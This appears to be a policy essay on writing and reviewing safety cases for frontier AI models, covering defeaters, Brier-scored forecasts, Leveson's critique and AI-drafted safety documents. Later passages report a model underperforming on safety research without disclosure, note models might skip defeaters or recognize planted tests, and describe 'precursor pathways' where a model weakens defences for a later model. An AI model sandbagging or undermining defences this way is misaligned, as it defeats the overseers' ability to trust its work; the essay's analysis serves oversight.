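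Templates are worth keeping because they save time and remind authors what to cover. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* suggests a way to keep standard text out of the difficult part. It separates the "risk argument", which contains only claims about how the system could cause a hazard and what prevents it, from "confidence arguments", which explain why readers should trust the evidence. A paragraph on the testers' qualifications belongs in a confidence argument and could be reused for every model the company releases, but the risk argument needs fresh reasoning each time.

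Reviewers could catch copied arguments by comparing each safety case with the previous one. If a model's score on a hacking test has doubled but the passage on cyberattacks is the same, the author would have to explain why the old reasoning still holds, as it may. But Feakins and colleagues warn against turning accepted arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should fit a particular system in a particular setting.

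Narrowing is the hardest form to prevent with a rule about the text, since every case needs a boundary. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw up their own list of routes to harm and compare it with the developer's. They also suggest that reviewers make some of their assessments before reading the developer's, to avoid being influenced by them. In their own analysis, they describe "precursor pathways", in which today's model, or staff who rely on it too heavily, weaken the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. An author who considers one model at a time could easily miss these pathways.

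The inferred rule would let reviewers add such a hazard to the safety case. The developer would then have to argue that the risk is low enough, reduce it, or admit that it has no answer. The White House council that dropped the worst-case requirement in 1986 complained that critics could always think of something worse, and AI reviewers could too. The rule might therefore limit reviewers to adding five hazards per review and require a credible route to harm for each.

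### One claim, written twice

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The company has a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks, and it detected no break-ins during a two-month trial with a small group of customers. The safety case template includes the sentence "The risk of misuse is acceptable." The table shows what the author would have to write instead.

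| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | In the six months after release, an outside investigator confirms at most five break-ins in which the attacker relied on the model |
| Probability | 90% |
| First defeater | In March, people got past the same filter on the company's previous model |
| Answer | Engineers have changed the filter, and none of the 40 methods that worked in March works now |
| Second defeater | The company can't monitor customers who use the model through another firm's cloud service |
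| Answer | None yet; this doubt lowered the probability from 95% to 90% |
| Owner | Dana Ruiz, head of safeguards, accepts the remaining risk and will restrict the model at the sixth break-in |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Of the two defeaters, the March failures are a rebuttal, and the gap in monitoring is an undercutting challenge, because two months without a detected break-in are weaker evidence if the company wasn't watching all its customers.

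The limit of five is still a judgment, and Ruiz would have to explain why five and not one or fifty. But a reader can now disagree with the number, and in six months everyone will know whether the company stayed within it.

The Brier score, a standard measure of how good somebody's forecasts are, makes the later check systematic:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the author gave forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If the investigator confirms five break-ins or fewer, the company's claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the investigator confirms more than five, it scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

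The formula gives authors a reason to write what they believe. If Ruiz thinks the chance of staying within the limit is 70%, writing 90% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Writing 70% gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better. Misstating a probability worsens the expected score by the square of the misstatement, here 0.2² = 0.04.

You can't judge a company's accuracy from one forecast, because unlikely things sometimes happen. But suppose the company makes twenty claims at 90% and only 14 come true. Its score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 20 = 0.25, no better than if it had written 50% every time. Readers would then have good reason to distrust the 90% claims in its next safety case.

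The score doesn't work for catastrophes. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and the company writes 0.1%, this tenfold understatement adds only 0.009², or about 0.00008, to its expected penalty. Authors should therefore forecast the smaller, more frequent failures that may come before a disaster, such as break-ins or bypassed filters.

Such events can be common even in industries that consider their accidents rare. In 2011 testimony to the US Senate, republished by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, MIT system safety specialist Nancy Leveson criticized the oil industry for calling its accidents low-probability events. The Gulf of Mexico had 79 reported spills between 2006 and 2009, about 20 a year. Buhl and colleagues propose that a developer who estimates how often a safeguard will work should track how often it actually does.

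A company could also improve its score by forecasting things that are nearly certain. Reviewers should therefore choose some of the questions and record their own forecasts for comparison. Someone other than the company should count the break-ins, since the company would have a reason not to find the sixth.

Some safety engineers distrust any number attached to a safety argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that methods for calculating confidence in an argument's conclusion give trustworthy results. The methods' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. This is a good reason not to calculate the 90% by multiplying guesses about each step, but a weaker objection to scoring, because a record of forecasts and outcomes is the kind of historical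 evidence the inventors usually left out.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson thinks regulators shouldn't certify systems on the basis of safety arguments at all. Leveson's reason, given in the 2011 slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, is that people can always find a way to argue that something is safe. Engineers who set out to prove a system is safe will concentrate on supporting evidence, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. In the Senate testimony, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture" whose employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

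Leveson would rather require engineers to follow a set process of hazard analysis, in which they look for ways the system could do harm. According to the slides, a team with no stake in the project did this for an American missile defence system and found so many ways it could launch a missile by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these cases every component worked as intended, as probably happened on the Nimrod. Leveson was reporting on her own method, but the six-month delay suggests that the people in charge took the findings seriously.

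Leveson also cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme. In a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she pointed out that it has an excellent record and doesn't use safety cases. The Navy created the programme after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. It lost the *Scorpion* in 1968, but had not yet certified that submarine under the programme.

The part of the argument based on accident rates is weaker. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a "bold statement". Drilling at sea was dangerous long before Britain required safety cases, so the comparison doesn't show that safety cases made it worse. In the 2014 discussion, Leveson warned that linking countries'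 accident rates to their style of regulation was "dicey at best".

Supporters of safety cases take the point about bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible, although they reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

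Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied to Leveson that every kind of regulation has this weakness, because a developer always chooses which facts to show the regulator. Leveson answered that a required process doesn't leave that choice to the developer. The 737 MAX suggests Chambers was at least partly right. Boeing followed the established certification process but left MCAS off its list of significant changes.

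A safety case can include some of Leveson's remedy. Barrett and colleagues followed her advice to begin a review by trying to show that the system isn't safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* applies the same idea to the people writing the case. They write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it and deal with them before writing the next. The paper demonstrates this on a simplified insulin pump, starting from the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use" and a log of three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The example makes the method easy to follow but can't show that it reduces bias.

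An outsider could also write the opposing argument. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party give the regulator a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. But the risk cases the ministry rejected, which Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod inquiry, were the operator's own documents under a new name. The ministry's decision therefore has little bearing on whether a risk case written by an independent opponent would help.

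### The safety engineers' critique of 2026

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that most published sketches start too late, with a developer arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. If AI developers adopt none of that practice, the record of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is no reason for them to write one.

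This criticism also applies to a rule that only requires a dated argument before release. By then the developer has finished training and can no longer, for example, remove information about biological weapons from the training data. The first dated version should therefore come before training, as Buhl and colleagues recommend, and a second before release. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come closer to this by calling for safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues.

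An AI developer writing an early safety case can't describe abilities the model doesn't have yet, but it can forecast them and write down what it will change if the model turns out more capable than expected. It can then check the forecast and the planned changes when it writes the second version.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize the arguments themselves. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. Requiring defeaters would help, because an author has to write out the steps of an argument before identifying the weak one. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout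 development. That is true of the practice they describe, but Greenblatt's worry is reasonable wherever a company starts writing its safety case after it has decided to release.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and short release cycles

Safety cases for frontier models contain trade secrets and sometimes information that could help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers must withhold some of this, but want them to disclose that the withheld evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The rules for the worked claim would also let a company redact its evidence but require it to publish its probability. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research hid the company's doubt about this. Publishing a probability that the speed had more than doubled would have conveyed that doubt without explaining how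 the company had become faster.

The worked claim would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, because it names the person who accepted the risk and records a doubt that this person left unresolved. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators could use safety cases after an incident to decide whether a developer had been negligent. Heavier penalties for omitted hazards than for recorded ones would help offset this legal risk. The forecasts may also offer some protection, since claims made with 90% confidence should fail one time in ten. A long record of accurate forecasts is evidence of care, though it might not persuade a jury looking at a single disaster.

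Barrett and colleagues recommend a no-blame culture in which the organization is the author of the case. Naming Ruiz as the owner could undermine that culture if the company blames Ruiz for every failed forecast. It would be fairer to judge owners on whether they dealt honestly with the doubts they knew about.

Time may be the most serious practical obstacle. One round of outside review took Barrett and colleagues about four person-months, spread over three months, and they don't know whether a faster review is possible. Six people working full-time could do that much work in about three weeks if they could divide it neatly. The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing things the published case lacked, such as a description of the system and its hazards. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

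Starting early also helps here, because reviewers could examine the argument while the model is still in training and leave only the test results for the final weeks. If they haven't finished by the launch date, the developer could postpone the release or limit it to customers covered by the reviewed part of the case. The developer would lose money, but a rule that is waived for every urgent launch would lead to late documents, as the privacy rules did.

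Someone also has to hire and pay the reviewers. In 2014 Leveson doubted that the US government could find enough people able to evaluate safety arguments, or would pay for them. The problem is smaller for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, but a regulator would compete with them for staff and, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, might have to pay unusually high salaries.

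Leveson also reported that some American companies liked safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedural standards. Frontier developers face few such standards so far. If governments introduce them, they could require developers to follow the standards and to use safety cases only for questions that the standards don't settle.

### Documents that AI writes

A language model can write a long, fluent safety case in minutes, so standard text now takes almost no effort to produce. It is also harder to detect. Hileman and colleagues found copying in pipeline assessments by comparing the words, but a model could reword the landslide passage for every pipeline, lowering the similarity score even if nobody had inspected the slopes. Reviewers of AI safety cases would therefore have to compare the reasoning and ask which claims have changed since the last case, and why. Forecasts, such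 as the number of break-ins, are harder to fake because reviewers can check them against what happens, whoever wrote them.

The same models could do some of the difficult work. A reviewer could have one check every step of an argument for counterexamples like the CrowdStrike failure, which the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case found. A false alarm would take a human reviewer a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed defeater could change the conclusion. Models could also check every figure in the case against the test records, which people find tedious and do badly.

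*RAG vs. Long Context* (Phan, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several leading models answered questions about environmental impact statements. The study came from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that built the searchable collection of NEPA documents. Many of the models did better on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, than on open-ended questions or problems to solve. Models have improved enormously since then, so the size of the gap is out of date. But an agency that wants a model to draft its analysis should still test the easy and hard parts separately, because a model could score well on average but be weak on the part that matters.

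A model may also do poor work on safety. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse on some safety research without disclosing it. That doesn't show that a model would hide defeaters in a safety case, but a developer can't assume that a short list of defeaters means the argument is sound, because the model may not have tried.

Reviewers can estimate how many defeaters a model has missed by planting some in the draft. Suppose they plant 20, and the model finds 12 of them (60%) along with 18 real ones. If the real ones are equally easy to find, there are about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 of them, and 12 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, since people tend to plant obvious defeaters, and a model might recognize a planted one as a test. Reviewers could also repeat the search with another company's model, or present the draft as an ordinary engineering report,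 and see whether more defeaters turn up.

A person has to accept the risk, no matter who or what drafts the claim. AI drafting makes it more important to check that this person understands the risk, because Ruiz could now sign a well-argued case without working through any of it. A reviewer could check this in ten minutes by asking Ruiz to explain, without the document, why the second defeater is still open.
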